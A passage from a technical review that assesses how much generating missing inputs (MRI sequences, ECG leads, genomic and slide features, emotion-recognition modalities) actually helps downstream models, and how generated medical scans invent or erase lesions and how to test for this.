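| Contrast T1 | 0.45 | 0.44–0.50 | 0.71 |

Segmentation suffers little when plain T1 or T2 is missing. Even a frozen segmenter loses only 3 to 6 points when zeros replace either sequence, and the better generators recover nearly all of that loss. But D3Seg also loses almost nothing in any region when either sequence is missing, so a developer who can retrain the segmenter has little reason to generate T1 or T2.

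Imputing FLAIR gives the largest gain over filling with zeros. A frozen segmenter almost fails without FLAIR, and SphereFlow brings its score to within about 0.015 of the score with complete input. Here too, training the segmenter to handle the missing sequence works about as well. Without FLAIR, D3Seg's score for the whole tumour falls from 93.0% to 90.4%, and its scores for the core and the enhancing tumour barely change. This loss is similar to the two-point loss in the FLAIR dropout study. T2 shows much of the same swelling as FLAIR, which explains why both a generator and a retrained segmenter can manage without FLAIR.

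Generation fails most often when the missing sequence is contrast T1. Three of the seven earlier generators did worse than zero filling, and the best of the seven gained only about 5 points. SphereFlow did much better but remained about 15 points below complete input. Segmenters trained for missing sequences also lose accuracy without contrast T1, but they appear to lose less. D3Seg drops about 9 points on average, and mmFormer about 10. These figures come from different test sets and can't be compared exactly, but they don't suggest that a frozen segmenter given the best generated scan beats a segmenter trained to work without one.

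The loss is greatest for enhancing tumour. Without contrast T1, D3Seg still scores 93% for the whole tumour, but its score falls from 91% to 82% for the core and from about 87% to below 70% for enhancing tumour. Rothert and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared a synthetic contrast T1 with a copy of plain T1 and with an empty input. Scores held up for the whole tumour and core but fell sharply for enhancing tumour.

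The reason is that the other three sequences show things that often accompany the gadolinium leak, such as swelling, dead tissue and displaced anatomy, but not the leak itself. A generator can infer from these that a tumour probably has an enhancing rim, but not exactly where the rim runs or whether this patient's tumour has one. FLAIR and T2 do directly show the extent of the whole tumour.

The same small shift also lowers Dice more when a region is thin. If a predicted band of tissue is off by one voxel, Dice is 0.97 for a band 30 voxels wide, because 29 of the 30 still overlap, but 0.67 for a rim three voxels wide. A low Dice score for enhancing tumour therefore doesn't by itself show whether the rim in a generated scan is slightly misplaced or invented.

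The SphereFlow paper presents one patient for whom the generated contrast scan led to an accurate outline of the enhancing tumour, and takes this as confirmation that the scan reproduces enhancement faithfully. Neither this one case nor the average of 0.71 can establish that. The average combines the regions, so the score for the enhancing tumour could be much lower. For example, scores of 0.90 for the whole tumour, 0.75 for the core and 0.48 for the enhancing tumour would give the same average.

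The gain also depends on the type of tumour. Ali and colleagues tested their glioma-trained system on 279 patients with meningiomas, which grow from the membranes around the brain. With all four sequences, it scored about 92% for enhancing tumour. Without contrast T1, it scored about 57%, almost identical to IM-Fuse, a segmenter that generates no missing features. The generated features had helped a little on gliomas, where the diffusion model had learned how enhancement relates to the other sequences. On meningiomas, they gave no visible advantage for enhancing tumour, the region that depends most on contrast T1.

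## Measuring the gain in signals, diagnosis, survival and emotion recognition

MRI sequences of the same head have much in common, so three of them provide a lot of information about the fourth. Other modalities, such as genes and tissue slides, are often less closely related. In studies of these other modalities, the reported effect of generating the missing data ranges from a clear loss to a gain of about 9%.

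### Heart signals

Zheng and colleagues measured the loss in MuteBench, their benchmark of physiological data. They did 810 runs across six models, nine datasets and three random seeds, with complete data and with 20% or 50% of the input missing, either as whole channels or as gaps.

The researchers tested a generator on only one dataset, PTB-XL, which contains 21,837 heart recordings (ECGs) labelled with five groups of diagnoses. An ECG has 12 leads, which record the heart's electrical activity from different angles, and each lead counts as a modality here. They trained three of the models twice, once on recordings with zeros in place of the lost signal and once on recordings that a diffusion model had filled in. The table gives AUROC.

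| Model | Share lost | Whole leads, zeros | Whole leads, generated | Gaps, zeros | Gaps, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIMB | 20% | 0.822 | 0.816 | 0.822 | 0.826 |
| CLIMB | 50% | 0.803 | 0.796 | 0.798 | 0.812 |
| Flex-MoE | 20% | 0.737 | 0.730 | 0.736 | 0.760 |
| Flex-MoE | 50% | 0.707 | 0.678 | 0.706 | 0.744 |
| ShaSpec | 20% | 0.860 | 0.851 | 0.863 | 0.867 |
| ShaSpec | 50% | 0.846 | 0.825 | 0.858 | 0.860 |

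When whole leads were missing, generation lowered AUROC in all six comparisons, by 0.006 to 0.028. It also lowered macro-F1, the average F1 over the diagnostic groups, by up to 0.120. For gaps within a lead, generation raised AUROC by 0.001 to 0.038. The largest gain was for Flex-MoE, which scored 0.772 on complete recordings, and it recovered more than half of what that model had lost.

The generator's design explains most of this contrast. It processes each lead without access to the other eleven. When a gap interrupts a lead, the remaining signal shows the patient's rhythm and the shape of each beat. When the whole lead is missing, the generator has no data from the patient. It also never trained on fully missing leads, since the gaps in its training data covered only 20% or 50% of a lead.

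Replacing the zeros may have done some harm too. A classifier trained on zero-filled recordings can recognise a missing lead by its flat line. The benchmark's software can mark absent leads, but the classifiers loaded the generated signals as ordinary data, apparently without such marks. As in the XOR example, a classifier that cannot distinguish real from generated inputs may learn to rely less on the real ones.

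The test therefore doesn't show that generating one lead from the others would fail, and ECGs are well suited to it. Six of the leads come from electrodes on the arms and legs, and any two of those six determine the other four by simple arithmetic. Lead III, for example, is lead II minus lead I. If each lead has a 50% chance of being missing, at least two of the six remain in 89% of recordings. A generator with access to them could restore the others of the six almost exactly, which would mainly help a frozen classifier. The six chest leads would be harder to restore.

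Even for gaps, training the classifier better could help more than generating the missing signal. In a separate control, Zheng and colleagues trained the same three models for 50 epochs at similar sizes. With zeros replacing half of each lead, CLIMB reached 0.829 and ShaSpec 0.894, both above their scores with generated signal in the table. ShaSpec was several times larger in this control, but CLIMB had the same number of parameters as before. Flex-MoE, at 0.716, still did better with generation.

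### Alzheimer's diagnosis

Hassanzadeh, Abrol and colleagues (2025) report the 9% gain in *A Generative Imputation Method for Multimodal Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*. Their classifier distinguishes people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people using a T1 scan, which shows brain shrinkage, and a connectivity map, which lists correlations between the activity of 53 brain components during functional MRI. The dataset has 2,923 samples from 986 people but only 414 connectivity maps, and about 400 samples have both modalities.

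A CycleGAN fills in the missing modalities, using one generator to turn T1 scans into connectivity maps and another to do the reverse. When a training sample has only a T1 scan, the first generator converts it into a map, the second converts the map back into a scan, and the loss penalises any difference from the original. This makes unpaired scans usable, but the reconstructed scan can match the original even if the generated map is wrong for that person, as long as the second generator can decode it. For samples with both modalities, the loss also compares each generated modality with the real one.

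The classifier reached 86.9% accuracy with generated data, a reported improvement of 9.4% over zero filling and 8.6% over subsampling, which uses only the complete samples.

These comparators are weak. About 86% of the T1 scans had no connectivity map, so for most samples the classifier had only T1 information, even if a generator had turned some of it into a map. The study does not report the obvious comparator, a classifier trained on all 2,910 T1 scans alone. Zero filling also did slightly worse than subsampling, which is odd because it gave the classifier about seven times as many T1 scans. Either the zero-filled model trained poorly, or the two models were tested on different cases.

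Another concern is that the same person's samples may appear in both the training and test sets. The researchers balanced the five folds by diagnosis but do not mention keeping each person's samples in the same fold, and people contributed about three samples each. If samples were assigned to folds at random, a test sample from someone with three would have a 96% chance of having at least one of the other two in the training set. A network could then score well partly by recognising individuals. This would affect the baselines too, so it doesn't by itself explain the gain.

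Shaji, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Imputation for Alzheimer's Disease Classification*, ran a more informative test on data from the same research programme. They used a diffusion model to generate the missing modality, diffusion-weighted MRI, from T1 scans. Diffusion-weighted MRI measures how water moves through tissue and is unrelated to diffusion models. The task was to classify people as healthy, having mild cognitive impairment or having Alzheimer's disease, and no one appeared in both the training and test sets.

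They started with 642 training scans that had both modalities and added T1 scans that had no matching diffusion scan. They filled the gaps with blanks, with the average diffusion scan for that person's diagnosis, or with generated scans. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, which is the average of the accuracies for the three groups, so chance is 33%. The T1-only model received the same number of added scans from each group.

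| T1 scans added | T1 only | Blanks | Diagnosis average | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 53.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
| 774 | 60.5 | 56.9 | 49.5 | 55.5 |
| 1,050 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 44.3 | 60.0 |

Without added scans, the model with both modalities had a balanced accuracy of 46.1%. Adding 1,050 scans, each paired with a generated scan of the missing modality, raised this to 60.0%. Using blanks instead of generated scans gave most of the same improvement, so Shaji and colleagues attribute it mainly to the additional real T1 scans. The T1-only model reached 63.8%, the highest in the study, with a different mix of 1,200 added scans.

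The remaining differences are too unstable to rank the methods. The standard deviations over five runs range from about 2 to 9 points in this table. Only 13 of the 137 test scans came from the Alzheimer's group, so classifying one more of those scans correctly raises balanced accuracy by 2.6 points.

There was also little to gain from adding diffusion scans, since a T1-only model scored 46.3%, about the same as the model with real ones. If the real modality does not measurably help at this sample size, a generated version is unlikely to. The generated scans were also not very faithful, with an average SSIM of 0.36.

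Filling in missing diffusion scans with the average for the patient's diagnosis did worst, probably because the averages reveal the diagnosis during training but not on the test set, where every diffusion scan is real. The study therefore measures only whether generated scans help in training, not whether they help when a diffusion scan is missing in use.

*An interpretable generative multimodal neuroimaging-genomics framework for decoding Alzheimer's disease* reports an accuracy of 0.926 with structural MRI, functional MRI and genetic data, although only 6.5% of its subjects had all three. Its framework generates compressed features instead of scans and outperformed two baselines that used other imputation strategies. The high accuracy may still come mostly from the modalities that were present.

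Hassanzadeh, Abrol and colleagues (2026) describe a diffusion-based successor to the group's earlier model in *From Structure to Function and Back Again*. They trained it on a larger set of 8,372 samples and report better fidelity than a plain diffusion model or a CycleGAN. They leave its effect on diagnosis to future work.

### Survival from slides and genes

*MUST* (Kim and Hwang, 2026) predicts cancer survival from genomic data and microscope slides of tumour tissue. The model is designed to separate what the two modalities share from what is specific to each, and it uses diffusion only for the modality-specific part.

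An encoder turns the slide into a vector g_P of 256 numbers, and another turns the genomic data into a vector g_G. Training encourages the decomposition

g_P = u_P + c and g_G = u_G + c,

where c is the shared part, and u_P and u_G are specific to the slide and the genes. Additional losses push the two modalities' estimates of c to agree, and push the three parts to be at right angles to one another. When the genomic data are missing, the model computes c as g_P − u_P, with no generator involved. A diffusion model then generates u_G, guided by c and by a learned vector that is the same for every patient. MUST averages five generated versions and passes the average, together with u_P and c, to the predictor.

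Although the parts are at right angles, they can still vary together across patients, so c may help to predict u_G. If it doesn't, the diffusion model can only draw a typical u_G, and averaging five draws brings the result close to mean filling. Kim and Hwang do not compare MUST with mean filling. They also average the draws before prediction, which can give a different answer from averaging the predictions, as in the X² example.

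MUST was tested on five cancers, with 347 to 899 patients each. The score is the concordance index (C-index), the share of comparable patient pairs in which the model assigns the higher risk to the patient who died earlier, and chance is 0.5. Averaged over the cancers, MUST scored 0.742 with both slides and genomic data, 0.716 without genomic data and 0.739 without slides. The best slide-only and genomic-only models each scored 0.700.

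This is a better comparison than one with zeros, but it doesn't isolate the effect of generation, because MUST has different encoders and trains them on both modalities together. Joint training could have helped the genomic encoder learn which patterns matter, even if the generated slide features contributed nothing. The near-perfect score without slides also reflects how little the real slides added. On three of the five cancers, MUST did slightly better with generated slide features than with real ones. Kim and Hwang suggest that generation filters out noise. That is possible, but the differences are at most 0.004, and the standard deviations are several times larger.

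Only one experiment compares results with and without the diffusion step. It covers 444 patients with cancer of the uterine lining, in a variant where some training cases lacked a modality. Zeros replaced the missing modality-specific part during training, and the test compared filling it with zeros against filling it with generated features.

| Incomplete training cases | Genomics missing, zeros | Genomics missing, diffusion | Slides missing, zeros | Slides missing, diffusion |
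|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.716 | 0.735 | 0.606 | 0.724 |
| 50% | 0.713 | 0.724 | 0.601 | 0.716 |

Diffusion added 0.011 to 0.019 when genomic data were missing and about 0.12 when slides were missing. On the same cancer, though, a model trained only on slides scored 0.754, above both diffusion results for missing genomics. When genomic data are missing, a developer would do better with the slide-only model, at least if it can be trained on all the slides, as this one was.

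The gain for missing slides looks more substantial, because the imputed score is also about 0.05 above the 0.669 of the best genomics-only model on this cancer. That 0.05 combines the effects of generation and joint training. Zero filling scored 0.606, which is below the genomics-only model, so part of the 0.12 gain over zero filling comes from repairing the damage that zeros do. Kim and Hwang report no zero-filled scores for the main version of MUST, which trains only on complete cases.

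### Emotion recognition

Emotion recognition from video usually combines the speaker's words, voice and face. *Incomplete Multimodality-Diffused Emotion Recognition* (Wang, Li and Cui, 2023) introduced diffusion to this task with IMDer, which generates low-level features of the missing modality from those of the available ones. Another network refines these features, and the whole system is trained together with the emotion predictor.

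The tests used two collections of opinion videos, CMU-MOSI with 2,199 clips and CMU-MOSEI with 22,856, at missing rates from 0 to 70%. Removing both the diffusion model and the refining network lowered average accuracy in classifying clips as positive or negative from 79.6% to 74.5% on MOSI and from 80.9% to 76.5% on MOSEI. Restoring only the refining network recovered 1.3 points on MOSI and 1.5 on MOSEI.

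The comparison favours IMDer because its generator learned from data that the version without a generator never received. The researchers applied the same missing rate in training and testing, but IMDer's loss compares each generated modality with the real one, including modalities that are supposed to be missing from the training case. In a dataset with real gaps, those targets wouldn't exist. The study also has no results for zero filling, mean filling or single-modality models. In the tests by Rheude and colleagues described earlier, IMDer did not reliably beat a plain transformer on hospital data.

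IMDer's scores for fixed combinations of modalities show that words matter far more than voice and face. On MOSI, accuracy was 85.7% with all three, 84.8% with words alone, and 63.6% with voice and face but no words. Generating voice and face could therefore add less than a point, while generating the words accurately could add up to about 22. Evidently, either voice and face didn't contain enough information to recover the words, or the generator couldn't extract it.

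*ADMC* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger baseline. They train a separate feature extractor for each modality, freeze all three, and train a diffusion model on the combined features. To generate missing features, the system starts with noise and reinserts the real features of the available modalities after every denoising step. A fusion network then combines the real and generated features. They train a separate fusion network for each combination of missing modalities.

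They also tested this system with zeros instead of generated features. If the zero-filled version also had a separate fusion network for each combination, it was effectively a set of models that each used only the available inputs. The table gives weighted accuracy (%) for recognising four emotions in the IEMOCAP dataset. The earlier methods also reconstruct missing features, but without diffusion.

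| Available | Best earlier method | ADMC with zeros | ADMC with diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 56.5 | 58.0 | 59.2 |
| Face | 52.5 | 58.1 | 59.8 |
| Words | 67.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 |
| Voice and face | 65.3 | 70.2 | 72.1 |
| Voice and words | 74.0 | 73.9 | 74.1 |
| Face and words | 72.6 | 74.3 | 75.2 |

Diffusion improved every row, by 1.3 points on average. On MIntRec, which tests recognition of 20 speaker intentions, the average gain was 0.5 points. Zhang and colleagues give no error bars, so the smaller gains may be noise. They mention mean filling as a common method but report no results for it.

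The paper reports improvements of 6.5% on IEMOCAP and 9.4% on MIntRec, which are relative gains over the best earlier method. The absolute gains are 4.2 and 4.3 points, and the zero-filled version achieves 2.9 and 3.8 of these. Most of the improvement therefore comes from training the feature extractors separately.

Another test used the generated features on their own. Word features generated from voice and face gave an accuracy of 51.9%, while the real words gave about 70%, as did the original voice and face. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call such results comparable to those with the original modalities. The generator thus lost much useful information, which does little harm only because the fusion network still receives the original voice and face.

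### Comparing the cases

The table shows the change each study reports when generated inputs replace the comparator. The measures differ, so the sizes of the changes cannot be compared directly.

| Study | Data with all modalities | Predictor trained on generated inputs | Comparator | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, whole leads | 21,837 recordings, but the generator used one lead at a time | Yes | Zeros, retrained | AUROC −0.028 to −0.006 |
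| Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) | About 400 samples | Yes | Zeros, or complete samples only | Accuracy +9.4% or +8.6% |
| Shaji and colleagues | 642 training scans | Yes | Blanks, retrained | Balanced accuracy −1.4 to +4.3 points |
| Kim and Hwang, uterine cancer | Part of 444 patients | No | Zeros, partly in training | C-index +0.011 to +0.118 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,284 or 16,326 training clips | Yes | Same system without generation | Accuracy +5.1 or +4.4 points |
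| Zhang and colleagues | All training clips | Yes | Zeros, apparently retrained | Weighted accuracy +1.3 or +0.5 points |

The largest gain in diagnosis comes from the smallest paired set, about 400 samples, where imputation was compared with zero filling and subsampling. Shaji and colleagues had more pairs and a T1-only comparator, and found no consistent advantage. The strength of the comparator seems to explain more of this difference than the quality of the generator, which would be expected to improve with more paired data.

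Redundancy between modalities makes a missing one easier to generate, but it also lets a retrained predictor get the same information from the modalities that are available. ECG leads from the arms and legs are an extreme example. When there is little redundancy, as when words are missing from a video, the real modality would help a great deal but the generator cannot reproduce it. Generation can help a retrained predictor most between these extremes, where a generator can learn from paired data a link that the labelled cases are too few to reveal.

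Retraining also reduces the advantage of generation, as it did in brain MRI. MUST's predictor was not trained on generated features, and its largest gain was over a zero-filling baseline that performed worse than a single-modality model. ADMC's gain of about a point is a more credible measure of what generation adds, because the comparator uses the same feature extractors and probably had its own retrained fusion network. That gain is also close to what PRIMO's results would suggest, since PRIMO never beat a single-modality model on intensive-care data.

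The Alzheimer's gain of about 9% has the weakest support, since it might disappear entirely in a comparison with a T1-only model. MUST's gain of 0.12 for missing slides and IMDer's gain of 4 to 5 points were also measured against weak baselines.

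## Checking generated inputs for invented or erased content

A generator can raise the average score on a task while adding false lesions to some patients' images and erasing real lesions from others. Test-set averages rarely reveal these errors, so developers have to look for them directly.

### What counts as a hallucination

The field has no agreed definition of hallucination. *DREAM*, a 2025 position paper on PET and SPECT scans by Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, defines hallucinations as abnormalities or artefacts that look realistic but prove false against a reference scan. It classes missing lesions and uniform shifts in brightness as ordinary errors instead.

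In *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025), Granstedt, Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration define a hallucination as any plausible error. They call it impactful if it harms the device's performance and benign if it doesn't. An erased tumour therefore counts as a hallucination if the resulting scan looks plausible. Plausibility depends on the user, who may be an expert, a layperson or another algorithm.

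The narrower definition is hard to apply consistently. Xia and colleagues' own examples include SPECT images with "false negative perfusion", which presumably means a real blood-flow defect disappeared. Another is a PET scan generated from MRI that shows too much glucose uptake in the temporoparietal lobe. Alzheimer's disease lowers uptake there, so the extra signal could hide the disease. Whether a false feature adds or removes a finding depends on whether the disease appears bright or dark.

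For imputation, it is more useful to ask what happened to each finding:

- An invented finding appears in the generated scan but not in the real one.
- An erased finding appears only in the real scan.
- An altered finding appears in both, but with a size, position or brightness that changes its meaning.

*Impact of non-contrast-enhanced imaging input sequences on the generation of virtual contrast-enhanced breast MRI scans* includes a case in which generated images erased a finding. A 63-year-old patient had a 16.2 mm breast lesion that enhanced after a gadolinium injection, and tissue analysis confirmed a carcinoma. The lesion did not enhance in the virtual contrast scans that a network generated without diffusion-weighted images as input.

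### Why even a perfect generator makes false lesions

Suppose a group of patients have identical observed inputs, and 30% of them have a bright spot on the missing scan. Let 1 stand for a spot and 0 for no spot. The table compares three generators, each of which achieves its own objective perfectly.

| Generator | Output | Spots invented | Spots erased | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
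| Minimises squared error | A faint spot of 0.3 for everyone | – | – | 0.21 |
| Picks the most probable scan | No spot for anyone | 0% of patients | 30% of patients | 0.30 |
| Samples faithfully | A full spot in 30% of scans | 21% of patients | 21% of patients | 0.42 |

The first generator's expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. The faithful sampler produces realistic scans, but it draws its spots independently of the real ones. It therefore invents a spot in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of patients and erases a real one in another 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%. On average, it gives a spot to 30 of every 100 patients, and only 9 of those 30 actually have one.

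Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, prove that this doubling of the squared error is general. Sampling from the correct conditional distribution always gives exactly twice the lowest possible squared error, which lowers PSNR by 3 decibels. They also prove that perfect realism, meaning that the generated images as a set follow the same distribution as real ones, never requires a larger error than that.

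*A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) shows that generated scans can match the overall distribution of real ones with less than double the lowest possible error. Suppose half the patients have a 10% chance of a spot and the other half a 50% chance. The lowest possible error is 0.17, and sampling faithfully from each patient's chances doubles it to 0.34. A generator that gives spots to 60% of the second group and nobody in the first matches the real overall rate of 30%, with an error of only 0.30. But repeated completions for a patient in the first group would suggest that a spot is impossible, when the real chance is 10%.

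Choosing the most probable scan creates a different problem. In one of Blau and Michaeli's experiments, a program removed noise from images, of which about 9% were blank and the rest showed handwritten digits. As the noise increased, the program more often chose a blank as the most probable answer. All blanks are the same image, so that image is more probable than any particular drawing of a digit. A generator that works this way tends to replace varied findings, such as tumours, with uniform normal tissue.

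Because of the information limit, no improvement to the generator can remove these errors. Granstedt and colleagues conclude that hallucinations must be expected when the training data cannot determine the missing image, as when generating CT from PET, and advise against using generators in such cases. The same problem partly affects contrast T1, which is why generated scans lose much of the enhancing tumour.

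### When the training data change the diagnosis

The calculation also assumes that the training patients resemble those the generator will be used on. Suppose it learned the 30% rate at a cancer centre and was then deployed at a hospital where only 5% of patients with the same observed inputs have a spot. It would still add spots to 30% of these patients' scans, and 95% of those spots would be false.

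Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, showed early on that training data can lead a network to add or remove tumours. They trained networks to turn FLAIR slices into T1 slices, using 1,700 simulated brain slices, half of them with tumours. For each of three kinds of network, they varied the share of tumour slices in the T1 training data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, producing 33 models in total. A classifier then labelled the translated versions of 300 test slices as healthy or containing a tumour.

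The CycleGAN, which trained on unpaired images, changed the most. Its FLAIR training slices were always half healthy and half with tumours, whatever the T1 slices contained. When all the T1 slices were healthy, it removed tumours from test images, and when all of them had tumours, it added tumours to healthy brains. The adversarial loss rewards images that resemble the T1 training set as a whole, so the network added or removed tumours to match that set. Missing information cannot explain these errors, because the FLAIR input shows the tumours.

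The other two kinds of network were trained on matched pairs. The classifier's labels were more stable for a conditional GAN, whose discriminator also receives the FLAIR slice. But the GAN's pixel error still varied with the share of tumours in the training data, and in the example images the tumours grew as that share rose. A network trained only on absolute pixel error was the least affected, and clearly failed only when its training data contained no tumours. When trained only on tumour slices, it could still translate healthy ones, probably because every tumour slice also contains healthy tissue.

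Cohen and colleagues call their example a caricature, and few developers would deliberately train on such lopsided data. Their classifier was only 80% accurate, so small differences between models mean little. But the share of sick patients in a hospital archive can easily differ from the share in the clinic that later uses the generator, and a rare disease may be missing from the archive.

### Paired models and diffusion models

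Later work found similar problems in diffusion models, which usually train on pairs. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Structural Hallucination in Image Translation with Local Diffusion*, report that these models create false structures when the input contains something they did not train on, such as a new type of tumour. They generate the unfamiliar region separately from the rest of the image, without retraining the model, which reduced misdiagnoses by 40% on medical images and 25% on natural ones. The method depends on finding the unfamiliar region first, so it may not help with a tumour that nobody has flagged.

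In a PET example from Xia and colleagues, a diffusion model produced clearer anatomy than a U-Net but also more false content. One image is weak evidence, but it matches the prediction from the calculation above.

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) examines erasure in accelerated MRI, where a network reconstructs an image from fewer measurements than usual. The researchers pasted details, including real anomalies, into other scans in ways that barely changed the measurements. The reconstructions generally resembled the scans without the pasted details. A real lesion that leaves almost no trace in the measurements can therefore be missing from an otherwise convincing image.

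Erasure is also the more common error in some tests with radiologists. In *Generating synthetic CEM from low-energy images using deep learning*, three readers compared real and synthetic contrast-enhanced mammograms. Mean sensitivity fell from 87.4% with real contrast to 72.1% with synthetic, so the share of abnormal findings that readers missed more than doubled. Specificity fell only from 92.3% to 90.0%, and the readers reported no false enhancement or artificial structures, so this generator hardly hallucinates by Xia and colleagues' definition.

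*Virtual contrast-enhanced maximum intensity projections from high-b-value diffusion-weighted breast MRI* also found lower sensitivity with virtual contrast than with real contrast. Reading the virtual images was about as accurate as reading the diffusion-weighted images they were generated from. This is consistent with the information limit, although the readers knew which type of image they were reading.

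*Toward deep learning replacement of gadolinium in neuro-oncology* (Moya-Sáez, de Luis-García and Alberola-López, 2023) reviewed 12 papers on synthetic contrast MRI. It found that networks often fail on small vessels and small lesions, and that poorly aligned input scans create false bright areas outside the real enhancement.

### Why fidelity metrics miss false lesions

Like the omitted tumour rim in the earlier example, a small false lesion barely changes PSNR. A generated brain scan with a PSNR of 26.2 decibels has a mean squared error of 0.0024 times the squared intensity range. A false lesion 10 mm across that is too bright by half the range would occupy 0.52 ml, or 0.04% of a 1.3-litre brain. It would add about 0.0004 × 0.5² = 0.0001 to the mean squared error, lowering PSNR from 26.2 to 26.0 decibels.

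*Towards Personalized Multi-Modal MRI Synthesis across Heterogeneous Datasets* (Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) presents PMM-Synth, a generator whose PSNR has a standard deviation of 1.4 to 2.2 decibels between test cases. That variation would hide a difference of 0.2 decibels. However, PSNR measured inside the false lesion alone would be only about 6 decibels.

In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) tested metrics on errors they had planted. They had a diffusion model enhance simulated low-quality brain scans and insert false tissue at known places in 1,450 slices. Some of the false tissue contradicted the low-quality input, and some was consistent with it. The consistent errors are closer to those in imputation, because a wholly missing scan leaves no measurements of its own for the generated one to contradict.

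The table gives each metric's AUROC for separating images with false tissue from images without it. For the last column, the researchers hand-labelled 300 outputs of other enhancement networks. Every metric was computed with the real scan available.

| Metric | Contradicts the input | Consistent with the input | Real network errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
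| Multi-scale SSIM | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| LPIPS, which compares network features | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| SHAFE with DINOv3 features | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

When false tissue was consistent with the input, PSNR and LPIPS were no better than chance at identifying the image that contained it. Multi-scale SSIM was much worse than chance, usually giving that image the better score. FID changed little, from 0.32 for ordinary reconstructions to between 0.36 and 0.43 with planted errors, but the overlap between real and generated tissue outlines inside the altered patches fell from 0.86 to 0.36.

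SHAFE, the researchers' own metric, compares features patch by patch and gives the most weight to the worst patches. Its lead on real network errors is more convincing than its lead on planted ones, since they developed it with the planted errors. Human labels are also uncertain, as two experts who marked false patches in 50 images agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

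*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) also compares images patch by patch. The researchers tuned their MRI version on false folds in the brain's surface, and it still detected other errors, such as the removal of a dark signal. Local scores seem to detect some kinds of error they were not tuned for.

All these methods need the real scan. *Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology* (2024) explains that a metric using only the generated image cannot detect a realistic hallucination, because the image can be a valid example of its type and still be wrong for the patient.

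### How to check a generator

Developers should start with complete test cases, hide one modality, and compare the generated version with the real one.

1. **Score lesions separately.** Liu and colleagues did this for CoPeDiT, computing absolute error and SSIM inside each tumour region. Because the regions come from the real tumour outlines, these scores detect erased and altered tumours but overlook a tumour invented somewhere else.

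2. **Count findings.** A detector or an expert lists the findings in both scans and matches them by location. The unmatched ones are the invented and erased findings, which developers should report separately and by lesion size. A detector also makes mistakes on real scans, so its error rate there is the baseline.

3. **Use blinded readers.** Radiologists first read the scans without knowing which are generated, and then compare each generated scan with the real one. Xia and colleagues suggest that they mark false content with a box, describe it briefly and rate its severity on a five-point scale. Readers should also read some real scans twice, since their reports would differ somewhat even if the generator were perfect.

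4. **Break down the results.** An average over all patients can hide failure on a rare disease or in one age group. The test set needs patients without the disease as well, because only they can show how often the generator makes a healthy person look ill.

5. **Test at another hospital.** A new hospital brings different scanners and a different share of sick patients. Moya-Sáez and colleagues found that most of the methods they reviewed still needed validation on larger datasets from several institutions and scanner manufacturers.

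The number of patients limits what such a test can rule out. If a generator invents no lesions in 20 patients, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is still 14%. With 300 patients, it falls to 1%. *Data Synthesis and Adversarial Networks* (Osuala, Kushibar and colleagues, 2022) offers a broader checklist of 26 measures that also covers topics such as reproducibility.

Once a generator is in use, there is no real scan to compare its output with. The spread across several completions can show that a feature is uncertain. Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues also trained a detector that receives only the low-quality input and the generated image. Its AUROC was 0.91 for planted errors that contradicted the input, 0.77 for planted errors consistent with it and 0.73 for real network errors. Such a detector can learn which features are often false. But in the spot example, it could not distinguish the 9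 correct spots from the 21 invented ones, because its inputs look identical for those patients.

### PMM-Synth and the radiologists' reports

PMM-Synth is one of the few generators whose developers had radiologists write full reports from its scans. Zhang and colleagues used four datasets: 983 glioma cases and 246 cases of immune-related brain disease from a Beijing hospital, and public collections of 292 gliomas and 232 strokes. Together these contain the usual four MRI sequences, diffusion-weighted imaging (DWI), and apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC) maps, which software calculates from diffusion scans.

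The generator is a GAN that accepts any subset of the six scan types and produces the rest. During training, the loss excludes scans a patient never had. The same sequence looks different from one dataset to another, so the network receives a number identifying the dataset and uses it to rescale and shift its features. PMM-Synth had the highest PSNR of the compared methods on 15 of 16 tasks. For the hospital's glioma patients, adding T2 and FLAIR to plain T1 as inputs raised the PSNR of the generated contrast scans only from 27.72 to 28.36 decibels.

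To test segmentation, Zhang and colleagues trained a U-Net on all four sequences of the public glioma scans, then gave it three real sequences and one generated sequence. They report higher Dice scores for the whole tumour, the core and the enhancing tumour than with U-Nets trained on three real sequences alone, but show the scores only in a chart. Stroke segmentation also improved, most notably when PMM-Synth generated ADC from FLAIR and DWI. That case is favourable because DWI already contains much of the information in an ADC map.

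The comparator is strong, but the scoring favours the generated scans. According to Zhang and colleagues, a model drew the reference outlines, as in the BraSyn validation tests. That model was the four-sequence U-Net, run on complete real scans. The same network segments the scans that include a generated sequence, so its output is compared with its own earlier output, while the three-sequence networks are compared with a different network.

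For the reporting study, two radiologists with six to ten years of experience read the scans of 20 randomly chosen glioma patients from the hospital. Each patient had four sets of six scans. One set was entirely real, and in each of the other three, PMM-Synth had generated three, four or five of the scans. The radiologists read the sets in random order, with time between sets from the same patient, and did not know which scans were real.

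Zhang and colleagues compared each report with the same radiologist's report on the real scans. They split the findings into separate statements and scored how well these matched. For the diagnosis, they calculated an F1 score over all the tumour grades and types that the radiologist named.

| Real scans in the set | Findings, first radiologist | Findings, second radiologist | Diagnosis, first radiologist | Diagnosis, second radiologist |
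|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, T2 and FLAIR | 0.974 | 0.871 | 0.886 | 0.945 |
| T1 and T2 | 0.972 | 0.893 | 0.849 | 0.982 |
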